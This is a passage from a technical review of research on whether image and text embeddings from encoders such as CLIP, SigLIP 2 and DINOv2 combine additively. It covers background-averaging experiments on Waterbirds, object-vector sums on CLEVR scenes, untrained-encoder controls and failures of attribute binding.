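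The ImageNet classifiers may be as additive as CLIP. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports a low average similarity at every layer of a standard vision transformer, although it compared vectors inside the network rather than final embeddings. If the ImageNet-21K transformer's average similarity were between 0.1 and 0.3, its centred score would be between 0.72 and 0.62, about the same range as CLIP's. The evidence that captions cause additivity therefore comes mainly from SigLIP 2, which also differs from the others in its training data.

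### One part can be enough

Suppose an encoder ignored the pasted object completely, so that the composite had exactly the same embedding as the background. Its score would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

where $c$ is the average similarity between unrelated pictures. For CLIP this is between 0.81 and 0.86, depending on which of the two values of $c$ we use. CLIP's actual score of 0.82 is no better than that. For SigLIP 2 the figure is 0.86, so its score of 0.91 does suggest that both parts contribute.

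CLIP's embeddings reflect both the object and the background, but the background seems to have more influence. When Zaazou and Thomas plotted CLIP's embeddings of birds on various backgrounds in two dimensions, the pictures grouped by background, and within each group by class of bird.

The score is lower when the object and background have unequal influence, even if addition is perfect. If an encoder gave the background four times the object's weight, an exact sum would score 0.94 at $c = 0.48$ but only 0.86 at $c = 0$. The penalty is therefore larger for encoders whose embeddings are less similar to one another, and DINOv2 may be one of them. Fitting the weights, subtracting the mean and trying mismatched objects would together make the comparison much fairer.

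### The same score for text

Zaazou and Thomas did report the similarity between the parts in the text version of the test. They took 5,000 pairs of words, such as "bird" and "swamp", and embedded each word separately in the phrase "a photo of a ...", then both words together in the same phrase. They also tested Word2Vec, an older method that learns one vector per word, and BERT, a language model trained only on text, for comparison. The last two columns are estimates from their figures.

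| Text encoder | Similarity of the two words | Score | Baseline | Estimated centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

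Zaazou and Thomas conclude that the text encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 are nearly as additive as Word2Vec, and much more so than BERT. Word2Vec's score is unsurprising, because the usual way to get a Word2Vec vector for a phrase is to average the vectors of its words. The larger SigLIP 2 encoder is a clear exception. Most of its lead over BERT (0.85 to 0.79) disappears once we allow for the similarity between the words. The fixed phrase "a photo of a" probably raises that similarity for CLIP and SigLIP 2, whereas BERT received the words without it.

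### Averaging away the background

Classifiers often learn to recognise the background instead of the object, and Zaazou and Thomas used additivity to tackle this problem. The standard test is Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water. In the hardest version, every landbird in the training data is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a classifier could label every training image correctly from the background alone. The test data contain all four combinations of bird and background, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four.

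If an embedding is roughly an object vector $v_o$ plus a background vector $v_b$, then pasting one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averaging the embeddings gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k \;\approx\; v_o + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_b^{(k)}.$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the mean background, which is the same for every object and so doesn't help to tell them apart. Its variance around that mean shrinks as $1/K$, so with 10 backgrounds it is a tenth of what it is with one.

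The $1/K$ rule holds for averages of any independent samples. Zaazou and Thomas confirmed it on embeddings of backgrounds without objects, so this measurement is not evidence of additivity. They also found that, as $K$ increased, the averaged embedding moved closer to the text embedding of the object's class and further from those of background categories, which is more relevant to additivity.

Even that does not require the embeddings to add well. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding has these values (the numbers are invented):

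| | On the sea | In a forest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Sparrow | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Moving from sea to forest lowers the gull's value by 6 but the sparrow's by only 2, so object and background do not simply add. No threshold separates the birds either, because the gull in the forest has a lower value than the sparrow on the sea. Their averages over the backgrounds are still clearly different. If the backgrounds are a fair sample, averaging removes both the effect of the background and its interaction with the object. Zaazou and Thomas also rely on this, since they expect departures from addition to average out.

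### Training towards the average

They then retrained the encoder so that each bird's embedding on any background would match its average embedding across backgrounds. They used about 5,000 birds, averaging each over 10 backgrounds, and excluded every photograph in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on the fully correlated version of Waterbirds.

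| Encoder before the final classifier | Worst-group accuracy, CLIP | Worst-group accuracy, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Retrained on the same composites with class labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Retrained towards the averages | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The middle row is a control for the extra data, and it accounts for most of the improvement. Training on birds on random backgrounds helps however the encoder represents them. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also trains classifiers on recombined objects and backgrounds, without assuming that embeddings add. The averages' advantage over the control varies with the starting model. When Zaazou and Thomas started from OpenAI's original CLIP, the control reached 87.4% and the averages reached 91.1%.

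Two further experiments suggest that averaging is not necessary for the Waterbirds result. The first set $K$ to 1, so that the target for each bird was its embedding on a single random background. Worst-group accuracy was still 87.1%, and it rose to 92.1% with 16 backgrounds. The second replaced the averages with two random perpendicular vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2%, even though these targets contain nothing from the original embeddings. Most of the resistance to backgrounds must therefore come from training the encoder to give a bird the same embedding on every background.

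The random vectors failed on CounterAnimal, a set of real photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. On two pairs of similar birds, worst-group accuracy was 11.7% and 7.1%. Average accuracy on both pairs was also far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the classifiers had learned the backgrounds and were misled when the backgrounds were swapped. Training towards the averages improved worst-group accuracy on both pairs by more than 10 percentage points over the original encoders, so the averages evidently preserve useful detail about individual birds. This is consistent with an additive encoder, but also with one that has substantial interactions that average out.

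The results also don't rise with the additivity score. SigLIP 2 scored 0.91 and CLIP 0.82, but their Waterbirds results were within a percentage point of each other. A more informative experiment would apply the same training to DINOv2. If it worked equally well there, the method would not depend on a high additivity score.

Retraining also removed much of CLIP's ability to recognise scenes. Its accuracy at recognising classrooms from a text description fell from 93% to 0%, and its accuracy for canyons from 92% to 1%. If an embedding is additive, one could in principle subtract the background's contribution without changing the encoder.

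*Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) embedded the background of each Waterbirds picture separately, then removed the component of the picture's embedding in that direction. Without any retraining, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 36% to 55% with a vision transformer and from 36% to 75% with a convolutional encoder. Removing the direction of one random Places photograph instead gave 43% and 48%, so some of the gain did not depend on having the right background. Berasi and colleagues also worked with existing embeddings, and report that their sums of concept vectors gave better results than methods designed specifically for this problem.

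These results are better evidence that backgrounds contribute a roughly separable direction, because the encoder didn't change. The transformer's accuracy on its worst group was still far below its 88% average. Imperfect addition could explain this gap. Lost information could also explain it, because the embeddings of a bird and its background overlap, so removing the background direction also removes some useful information about the bird.

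## Scenes with two objects as sums of object vectors

The tests with canvases and pasted backgrounds embed each part in its own picture, so any change to an object when it joins a scene counts as a failure of additivity. Uselis and colleagues instead estimate each object's vector from two-object scenes. They average the embeddings of all the scenes that contain the object, add the averages for two objects, and compare the sum with the embedding of the scene that shows both.

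The scenes must pair each object with many others, so the experiments used three sets of rendered or drawn images. CLEVR shows simple solids in 8 colours and 3 shapes, giving 24 objects and 576 scenes, one for every ordered pair of objects. CLEVR-2D replaces the solids with flat squares, circles and triangles. PUG:SPARE looks more like photography and shows pairs of animals from 8 species in 12 colours. It has 7,392 scenes, which matches the number of ordered pairs of animals that differ in both colour and species.

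### Estimating an object's vector

Suppose an embedding is a single number, and that after we subtract the overall mean, nine scenes have these values (the numbers are invented):

| | Cube on the right | Sphere on the right | Cylinder on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube on the left | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sphere on the left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cylinder on the left | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The simplest estimator gives each object one vector. Five scenes contain a cube, with values 4, 3, 2, 1 and −2, so the cube's vector is their mean, 1.6. The sphere's is 0 and the cylinder's is −1.6. For a cube on the left and a cylinder on the right, the vectors sum to 0, but the true value is 2.

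A second estimator gives each object a separate vector for each position. The cube's vector is 3 on the left and 1 on the right, and the cylinder's vector is −1 on the right. The sum for the same scene is 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the embedding exactly. Over all nine scenes, R² is 1 with position-specific vectors and 0.77 with one vector per object. This imaginary encoder is perfectly additive, but it gives the left object three times the weight of the right one, which a single vector per object cannot represent.

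When every object appears with every partner, the averages for each object in each position are the "ideal words" of Trager and colleagues, with the left object and the right object as the two parts. They therefore give the closest possible additive fit.

The third estimator uses pictures that show the object alone. It is the closest to the earlier tests, and Uselis and colleagues use it only to edit embeddings.

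We have to subtract the mean embedding first, or the sum of two object vectors would count it twice. If the average cosine similarity between scenes were 0.5, counting it twice would lower R² by 1. The published formula for R² does not show the subtraction, but the reported scores are too high to be plausible without it.

### How well the sums rebuild scenes

Uselis and colleagues report two scores besides R², both using position-specific vectors. For retrieval, they find the real scene embedding closest to the sum and check whether that scene contains the right objects. For classification, they apply linear classifiers trained on real embeddings to the sum, and count the result as correct only if every object in the scene scores higher than every absent one.

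| Encoder | Scenes | R², one vector per object | R², position-specific | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | PUG:SPARE | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | CLEVR-2D | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| CLIP | CLEVR | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DINOv2 | PUG:SPARE | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR-2D | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 | CLEVR | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
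| untrained | PUG:SPARE | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.90 |

The sums account for 75% to 88% of the variance in the trained encoders' embeddings. The comparable estimate for two ImageNet photographs on a canvas was about 37%. Replacing the PUG:SPARE embeddings with random vectors gave an R² of 0.01, so the high scores do not come from having many vectors to fit.

Retrieval is a less reliable test than it looks because the averages, as defined, include the scene that they are then used to rebuild. In a position-specific sum, that scene has twice the weight of any other. This barely affects R², but in a set as small as CLEVR, it would often be enough to retrieve the right scene even if the embeddings were unrelated random vectors with 512 entries.

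Classification accuracy is even weaker evidence of additivity. The untrained encoder scores 0.90 on its sums, although classifiers identify the objects in its real embeddings only 71% of the time. A linear classifier's score for an average embedding is the average of its scores for the individual scenes, so averaging removes much of the variation that causes mistakes. Sums of these averages are therefore easy to classify whether or not the encoder's embeddings are additive.

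DINOv2 has a higher R² than CLIP on all three sets but lower retrieval scores. One likely reason is that it represents shape much more strongly than colour. When Uselis and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, DINOv2 placed objects of different shapes far apart and objects of similar colours close together. A sum of object vectors that captures shape well can therefore account for most of the variance and still be closer to the embedding of a scene with the wrong colour than to that of the correct scene.

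### Replacing one object with another

If scene embeddings are sums, it should be possible to edit them. Let $z$ be the embedding of a red cube beside a blue sphere. Then

$$z - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

should be close to the embedding of a green cube beside a blue sphere. Uselis and colleagues made such edits, changing one attribute of one object each time, and checked whether the closest real embedding was that of the intended scene.

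| Scenes | Encoder | One vector per object | Position-specific vectors | Vectors from single-object images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| CLEVR | DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CLEVR-2D | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| CLEVR-2D | DINOv2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| PUG:SPARE | CLIP | 0.86 | 0.94 | – |
| PUG:SPARE | DINOv2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | – |

The edit test is better evidence than retrieval of rebuilt scenes. It starts from the original scene's embedding, so using unrelated random vectors would leave the result closest to the original, which counts as a failure.

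The last column is the most persuasive because its vectors come from single-object pictures rather than from the two-object scenes themselves. Subtracting one single-object embedding from another also cancels what the pictures share, such as the background and the fact that they contain only one object. CLIP's 0.97 on CLEVR therefore means that changing a red cube to a green one shifts the embedding in much the same way with or without a sphere beside it.

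The step need not be exactly the same. A step of the right length can be off by up to 60 degrees and still bring the embedding closer to the intended scene than to the original. Other scenes in the set make the test somewhat stricter, but retrieval can still succeed despite a sizeable error.

The table covers only scenes whose two objects differ in both colour and shape. When the objects share one of these, CLIP's retrieval on CLEVR falls to 0.38 with one vector per object and to 0.08 with vectors from single-object images. DINOv2's falls to 0.30 and 0.13. In CLEVR, 240 of the 576 ordered pairs share a colour, a shape or both. So edits can fail in a large part of the set even when R² for the whole set is about 0.8. PUG:SPARE has no such scenes, so the problem cannot show up in its results.

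Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of similar objects overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the other. Suppose an encoder represents red equally strongly whether a scene contains one red object or two. Subtracting the vector for a red cube would then also remove the redness of a red sphere beside it. Their finding that weaker edits often work better in these scenes fits this explanation.

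### More objects and more realistic pictures

For CLEVR scenes with three objects, the sums reach an R² of 0.72, somewhat below the scores for two. When the objects partly hide one another, R² falls only to 0.70, although retrieval drops from 0.76 to 0.65. Overlap seems to matter little to the overall fit, at least for simple solids.

To approximate photographs, Uselis and colleagues used Google's image generator Nano Banana 2 to make 625 studio pictures, such as a striped mug beside a floral backpack. They combined five objects with five patterns. The objects' size, shape and colour varied between pictures, as did each pattern's appearance.

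The sum of two object vectors retrieved the right picture 54% of the time, but the problem with retrieval in small sets applies here too. The edits are more informative. After editing, 95% of embeddings were closer to the intended picture than to the original, and 68% were closer to it than to any other picture. These results suggest that addition also works beyond rendered solids. However, the pictures are still very different from street scenes, and without an R² we cannot tell how much of each embedding the sums capture.

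### Why DINOv2 does well here

DINOv2 scored lowest of the vision transformers in the test with pasted backgrounds, yet here its R² is higher than CLIP's throughout. This is partly because R² excludes the shared mean, unlike the cosine that Zaazou and Thomas used. But excluding the mean can only narrow the gap between the encoders, not raise DINOv2's own score. Its cosine of 0.66 in the pasted-background test corresponds to at most 44% of the variance, while the sums here account for at least 78%.

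The source of the vectors probably matters more. Suppose an object always contributes the same vector to scenes with another object, but this vector points 50 degrees away from the embedding of the object alone. Summing the separate embeddings would fit badly, even though summing averages over scenes would fit perfectly. The averages also have the right lengths, with longer vectors for objects that have more influence, whereas the pasted-background test weighted both parts equally.

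The edits support this explanation. When Uselis and colleagues replaced the averages with vectors from single-object images, the share of edited CLEVR embeddings that classifiers recognised correctly fell from 0.98 to 0.86 for CLIP and from 0.97 to 0.77 for DINOv2. On CLEVR-2D, it fell from 0.98 to 0.92 for CLIP and from 0.97 to 0.72 for DINOv2. The embedding of an object on its own apparently predicts its contribution to a two-object scene less well in DINOv2 than in CLIP. This may be partly because DINOv2 is trained without captions, which can describe an object equally well whether it appears alone or with another, but nobody has tested this.

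The parts also differ. Two solids of similar size affect the picture in similar ways, whereas a pasted object covers some of its background and may change how the rest looks as a scene. A fair comparison would apply the averaging method to the pasted composites, with many objects per background and many backgrounds per object.

### How much an untrained encoder achieves

The main reason for caution is the result for the untrained encoder in the first table. Its weights are random, so it has learned nothing about animals, yet sums of object vectors still account for 47% of the variance in its embeddings, or 53% with position-specific vectors.

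Jacob and colleagues' untrained network passed a test of averaging because it responded almost identically to every picture. That effect can't explain this result, because R² measures only the differences between embeddings, so something in the design of the encoder must make those differences partly additive.

The likely cause is the way a vision transformer combines patches. Imagine an encoder that processes each patch separately and averages the results:

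$$f(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} g_p(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is one of the $P$ patches and $g_p$ can be any function at all. If the left object lies in one group of patches and the right object in another, the average splits into a part for the left object, a part for the right one and a part for the background. Replacing the left object changes only its own part, whatever stands on the right. The embedding is then exactly additive with position-specific vectors, even if every $g_p$ is random.

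For example, the average colour of a picture is perfectly additive for objects that do not overlap, but it cannot be used to tell a cat from a dog of the same size and colour.

A real transformer mixes information between patches, so it does not fit this formula exactly. But each layer adds to a patch's existing vector, and with random weights, attention is probably spread fairly evenly across patches. The result may be close enough to an average over patches to explain an R² of about 0.5.

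Training then reduces the unexplained share on PUG:SPARE from 47% to 16% with position-specific vectors, or from 53% to 25% with one vector per object. R² is a share of the variance, and the two encoders' embeddings vary for different reasons, so CLIP's 0.84 can't be divided into 0.53 from the design and 0.31 from training. The untrained encoder's embeddings presumably differ because of colours and textures in particular places. A trained encoder has to recognise a species from many patches together, which requires the kind of mixing that could destroy additivity. Its embeddings are nevertheless more additive, so training has a real effect, though a smaller one than one would infer from R² alone.

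We do not know how large this effect is for the other results, because Uselis and colleagues report results for the untrained image encoder only on PUG:SPARE. An untrained encoder might score higher on CLEVR, where the objects are separate and so suit an average over patches particularly well. The most useful missing control is to repeat the edits with an untrained encoder, using vectors from single-object images.

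Another experiment shows why such controls matter. Uselis and colleagues subtracted both objects' vectors from each scene embedding and trained new classifiers on what was left. For CLIP, accuracy at recognising objects fell from 0.96 to 0.01, while subtracting the vectors of randomly chosen objects left it at 0.92. They take this as evidence that the object vectors make objects recognisable. But accuracy for the untrained encoder also fell, from 0.71 to 0.00. The drop is largely a result of the method, because linear classifiers rely on differences between the average embeddings of different classes, and subtracting those averages removes the differences in any encoder.

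### Untrained text encoders

The results for captions are similar. For captions that name two objects, sums of object vectors reach an R² of 0.90 for CLIP and 0.47 for an untrained text encoder. With position-specific vectors, these values rise to 0.92 and 0.69. Trager and colleagues had already concluded that text embeddings are compositional at initialisation. They measured how far the embeddings of attribute-object captions lie from their closest additive fit and from one another.

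| Captions | Encoder | Distance from additive fit | Distance between captions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | trained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| MIT-States | untrained | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| UT Zappos | trained | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| UT Zappos | untrained | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The untrained encoder's embeddings are closer to the additive fit, but they are also much closer to each other. The last column, calculated from the other two, adjusts for this. By that measure, training makes the embeddings more additive, slightly for MIT-States and substantially for UT Zappos.

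The untrained encoder's regularity also depends on repeated words. "A red car" and "a red house" share a word, so their embeddings share a contribution even if the encoder hasn't learned what "red" means. Trager and colleagues found roughly parallel steps in sets of such phrases both before and after training. For "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", or for countries and their capitals, the pattern appeared only in the trained encoder. A similar test for images, though not an exact counterpart, would compare scenes in which the same kind of object looks different each time. Averages over raw patches would then have much less in common across scenes, so additivity would be better evidence that the encoder has learned the concept. The generated studio pictures come closest, but they lack an untrained baseline.

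### Images generated from sums

Trager and colleagues ran the test in reverse, adding text vectors first and then using Stable Diffusion to generate images from the sum. The prompt "a photo of a green house" produced greenhouses. The sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house", estimated from five colours and four objects, produced houses painted green. Adding a third vector for a setting worked for a beach or a street but not for "underwater" or "in a volcano". These sums used the text encoder's full output for every token, which contains much more information than a single embedding.

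*Playing with Vision Embeddings* illustrates this with DINOv3. It adds two directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, then adjusts an image's pixels until its embedding points as nearly as possible in the direction of the sum. Adding the directions for corn kernels and a triumphal arch gave an arch made of corn, and adding those for corn kernels and screws gave screws lying on corn.

Both images contain both concepts, as addition predicts. This is weak evidence, because the procedure produces an image for any direction, including directions that no photograph's embedding would have. But the images do illustrate an ambiguity in the sum, which doesn't specify whether the concepts should merge into one object, as in the first image, or appear as two separate things, as in the second.

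## Where sums fail: attributes, crowded scenes and unfamiliar combinations

The sum of separate vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere is the same for a red cube beside a blue sphere as for a blue cube beside a red sphere. To distinguish the two scenes, an encoder must also represent which attributes belong to which object, which is called binding.

Whole objects can still add if the vector for "red cube" includes a remainder $r$, which "red" and "cube" contribute only in combination:

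$$u_{\text{red cube}} = v_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}}.$$

When we subtract the swapped scene from the original, the attribute vectors cancel, and what is left is

$$(r_{\text{red cube}} + r_{\text{blue sphere}}) - (r_{\text{blue cube}} + r_{\text{red sphere}}).$$

This difference is zero exactly when the four object vectors form a parallelogram. This is a problem because the arguments from conditional independence and from unseen combinations both support a parallelogram. An encoder that represents each object as an exact sum of attribute vectors, and each scene as the sum of its objects, cannot distinguish the two scenes.

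Using separate attribute vectors for each position is not enough for a linear classifier to tell which colour goes with which shape. Suppose "red on the left" and "red on the right" have different vectors, and a scene contains a cube and a sphere, one red and the other blue. Its embedding is then the sum of a term for the order of the colours and a term for the order of the shapes, so the four possible scenes form a parallelogram. The two scenes with a red cube, on the left in one and on the right in the other, are at opposite corners, and no linear classifier can separate one diagonal from the other. If a linear classifier can read the pairing from real embeddings, they must contain more than position-specific attributes.

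### Reading the pairing from an embedding

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* trained one linear classifier for each kind of object. The classifier for cubes, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of a two-object scene. The test used pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in training, though each had appeared there with other objects. Accuracy was 96% on images of CLEVR's solids, 95% on images of PUG:SPARE's animals, and 100% on captions for both datasets.

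The paper compares these figures with a chance level of 12%, from guessing one colour out of eight. A stricter baseline is a classifier that identifies both colours in the scene but picks at random which one belongs to the cube. On CLEVR, where one scene in eight has two objects of the same colour, this classifier would be right 56% of the time, and CLIP is still far above that.

A third dataset, PUG:SPAR, gave 99%, but this is weaker evidence because its left-hand animal is always blue or grass-covered and its right-hand one is always red or stone. A classifier could therefore predict the colour from the animal's position. The paper introduced PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

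As a control, the paper trained encoders only to list a scene's attributes, without assigning them to objects. Linear classifiers then found the right colour 66% of the time from image embeddings and 85% from caption embeddings. Both figures exceed 56%, so even this training leaves some binding information in the embeddings, especially for text.

Another experiment hid a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings detected it more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. The paper takes this as evidence of binding, but a sum of attributes could also succeed if it reflected how many objects have each attribute. There are as many red objects as cubes unless the red sphere is present, which adds one more red object, and a linear classifier can read that difference from the sum.

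### A small share of the variance

Uselis and colleagues measured the share of variance in scene embeddings that attributes can account for. They applied the same averaging method as for objects, with position-specific vectors, to PUG:SPARE and a set of generated captions.

| Embeddings | R², sums of attribute vectors | R², sums of object vectors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Untrained, images | 0.34 | 0.53 |
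| CLIP, captions | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Untrained, captions | 0.56 | 0.69 |

Objects explain 13 percentage points more of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings than attributes do. In the untrained encoder the gap is 19 points, so training mostly increases the share that attributes explain on their own. The gap also depends heavily on the method. When each attribute has a single vector regardless of position, attributes explain only 30% of the variance in CLIP's embeddings, while objects still explain 75%.

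Uselis and colleagues then subtracted the attribute vectors from each image embedding and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.05 for attributes, but only from 0.96 to 0.85 for whole objects. A second set of results in the supplement, for the same encoder and images, has a larger drop for objects, from 0.88 to 0.73.

The subtraction leaves the remainders $r$, which average out over all red animals, so they have no common "red" direction and no classifier can recognise red in the embedding. Each red animal still has its own remainder, so a classifier for red zebras can still recognise a red zebra.

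The method largely causes the loss of attributes, as it did when Uselis and colleagues subtracted object vectors. In the untrained encoder, attribute accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.06. Object accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.66, so an encoder can retain some binding without learning it, probably because a zebra's colour and outline appear in the same patches.

The pairing of colours with animals can take up little variance because it contains little information. If we ignore left and right, PUG:SPARE has 3,696 combinations of two coloured animals. Identifying a combination takes about 12 yes-or-no questions, and only one of those is about the pairing.

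A high cosine can hide the loss of this information, as an invented example shows. Suppose "cube" and "sphere" are vectors of length 1, each colour has length 0.3, and each coloured object adds a remainder of length 0.2. If all these vectors are perpendicular, a two-object scene has a squared length of $2 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 2.26$, and the remainders make up 3.5% of it. The sum of the attribute vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to both the scene and the scene with the colours swapped. If the encoder lost both remainders whenever two objects appeared together, the embedding would contain nothing about which colour went with which object, but a composite-image probe would still give a cosine of 0.98. The cosine of 0.76 for ImageNet photographs leaves far more room for such losses.

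### Why CLIP still picks the wrong caption

CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but CLIP does not use it when matching images to captions. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, CLIP had to choose between a scene's correct caption and one with the attributes swapped between objects. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, 51% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE.

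The invented example illustrates two possible explanations. If a caption had the same embedding as its picture, the correct caption would have a cosine similarity of 1 with the picture, and the swapped one 0.965. Other differences between pictures and text could easily outweigh a gap that small. A classifier avoids this problem because it can give the relevant directions more weight, whereas cosine similarity weights all directions equally.

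Alternatively, images and captions may have different remainders for the same object. If the image remainder for "red cube" is perpendicular to the text remainder, both captions score 0.965 and choosing between them by score is no better than chance.

The second explanation has some support. The paper compared the weights of its image classifiers with those of its caption classifiers and found cosine similarities of only 0.09 to 0.20. It then kept both encoders frozen and trained a matrix $A$ to transform the text embedding $t$, so that its score with the image embedding $i$ becomes $i \cdot At$. The training included swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97% on the three datasets, and the cosine similarities rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Training without swapped captions worked almost as well, with accuracies of 90% to 97%.

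The gains were smaller on photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy on a test of swapped attributes rose from 63% to 69%, but accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs from text fell from 56% to 46%. The paper suggests that CLIP's original training never aligned the pairings because its objective does not depend on them. Few batches would contain both a caption and its swapped version, so recognising the right attributes and objects is usually enough to match an image to its caption.

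### Crowded scenes

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that binding, meaning which attributes belong to which object, is harder to read from images when scenes contain more objects. Accuracy fell to about 0.6 for CLEVR scenes of up to ten objects, while accuracy for captions stayed above 0.8.

The scoring exaggerates the decline for images. CLEVR has only three shapes, so a scene with ten objects contains three or four cubes on average, and an answer counts as correct only if it gets every cube's colour right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.6 per answer would correspond to about 0.86 per cube.

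Matching a picture with the name of one object in it also gets harder as the number of objects grows, because a sum of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each of them. The similarity is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found a similar decline on COCO photographs. Beyond six to eight objects, a photograph's embedding was no closer to the names of its objects than the embedding of random noise was.

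In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested whether text vectors for separate objects could be combined to search for crowded scenes. They used 1,000 CLEVR-style images, each with at least two objects, and queries that gave every object's size, colour, material and shape. When CLIP embedded the whole query at once, the right image was among the top ten results for 23.0% of queries. When they embedded each object's description separately and averaged the vectors, this fell to 9.4%. Averaging made 998 of the 1,000 queries worse on at least one attribute. On annotated photographs from Visual Genome, averaging lowered the top-ten rate from 25.9% to 20.8%.

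Differences in method may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that sums of object vectors account for 92% of the variance in two-object captions. Those vectors were averages over captions that each named two objects, whereas Prakash and colleagues embedded each description alone. They also matched text with images, so mismatched remainders would worsen their results even if text embeddings added perfectly.

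When Prakash and colleagues kept the objects separate and matched them one by one, the right image was in the top ten for 68.2% of the CLEVR-style queries. However, they took the candidate images' object vectors from written annotations, not from the images. The result shows that separate object vectors are useful, but not that they can be extracted from a single image embedding.

### Combinations the encoder has not seen

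The matrix that improved caption matching was trained on every combination of colour and object. On an older dataset that leaves some combinations out of training, such as brown cubes, its accuracy was 1.29%, and retraining the whole of CLIP gave 0.25%. Both scores are far below the 25% that Kang and colleagues give for random guessing on a benchmark from the same source, so both models had probably learned to favour the combinations they were trained on.

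We would expect this if the remainders worked like entries in a lookup table. The vectors for "red cube", "blue cube" and "red sphere" would then contain no information about the remainder of "blue sphere", so a matrix trained on the first three would not generalize to the fourth.

Uselis and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its objects' attributes. They then measured how well linear classifiers trained on real embeddings recognised the contents of the predicted ones. The test scenes contained only objects left out of training.

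| Embeddings | Attributes recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2, images | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, captions | 1.00 | 0.21 |

These are the best results over many network sizes and training settings, and two other kinds of model did no better. Two colours and two shapes allow four objects, and a random ranking puts the right two on top one time in six (17%). The networks therefore predicted the attributes almost perfectly but seem to have learned next to nothing about how these bind in new objects.

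Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for turning attributes into objects is too complex to generalise. The failure to generalise could also be due to the small image sets, which had at most 96 different objects to learn from.

Multiplication would be a simpler rule. Suppose an object's remainder is the entry-by-entry product of its color and shape vectors, with red = (2, 1), blue = (1, 2), cube = (4, 1) and sphere = (1, 4). The red cube and the blue sphere then have remainders of (8, 1) and (1, 8), which sum to (9, 9). The blue cube and the red sphere have remainders of (4, 2) and (2, 4), which sum to (6, 6). The two scenes now have different sums, and anyone who knows the vectors for "blue" and "sphere" can calculate the remainder of a blue sphere without having seen one.

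Uselis and colleagues tested whether encoders can learn such a rule by training pairs of transformers from scratch on artificial scenes of one or two objects. One transformer embedded the scene, the other embedded a query for an attribute or an object, and cosine similarity scored the match, as in CLIP. For objects that had never appeared in training, the models had to rank the objects in a scene above those formed by swapping their attributes.

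With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to recognise the rest reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, raising the share from 30% to 40% took accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. The scenes in these experiments were lists of symbols, but results were similar for pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy and overlapping ones.

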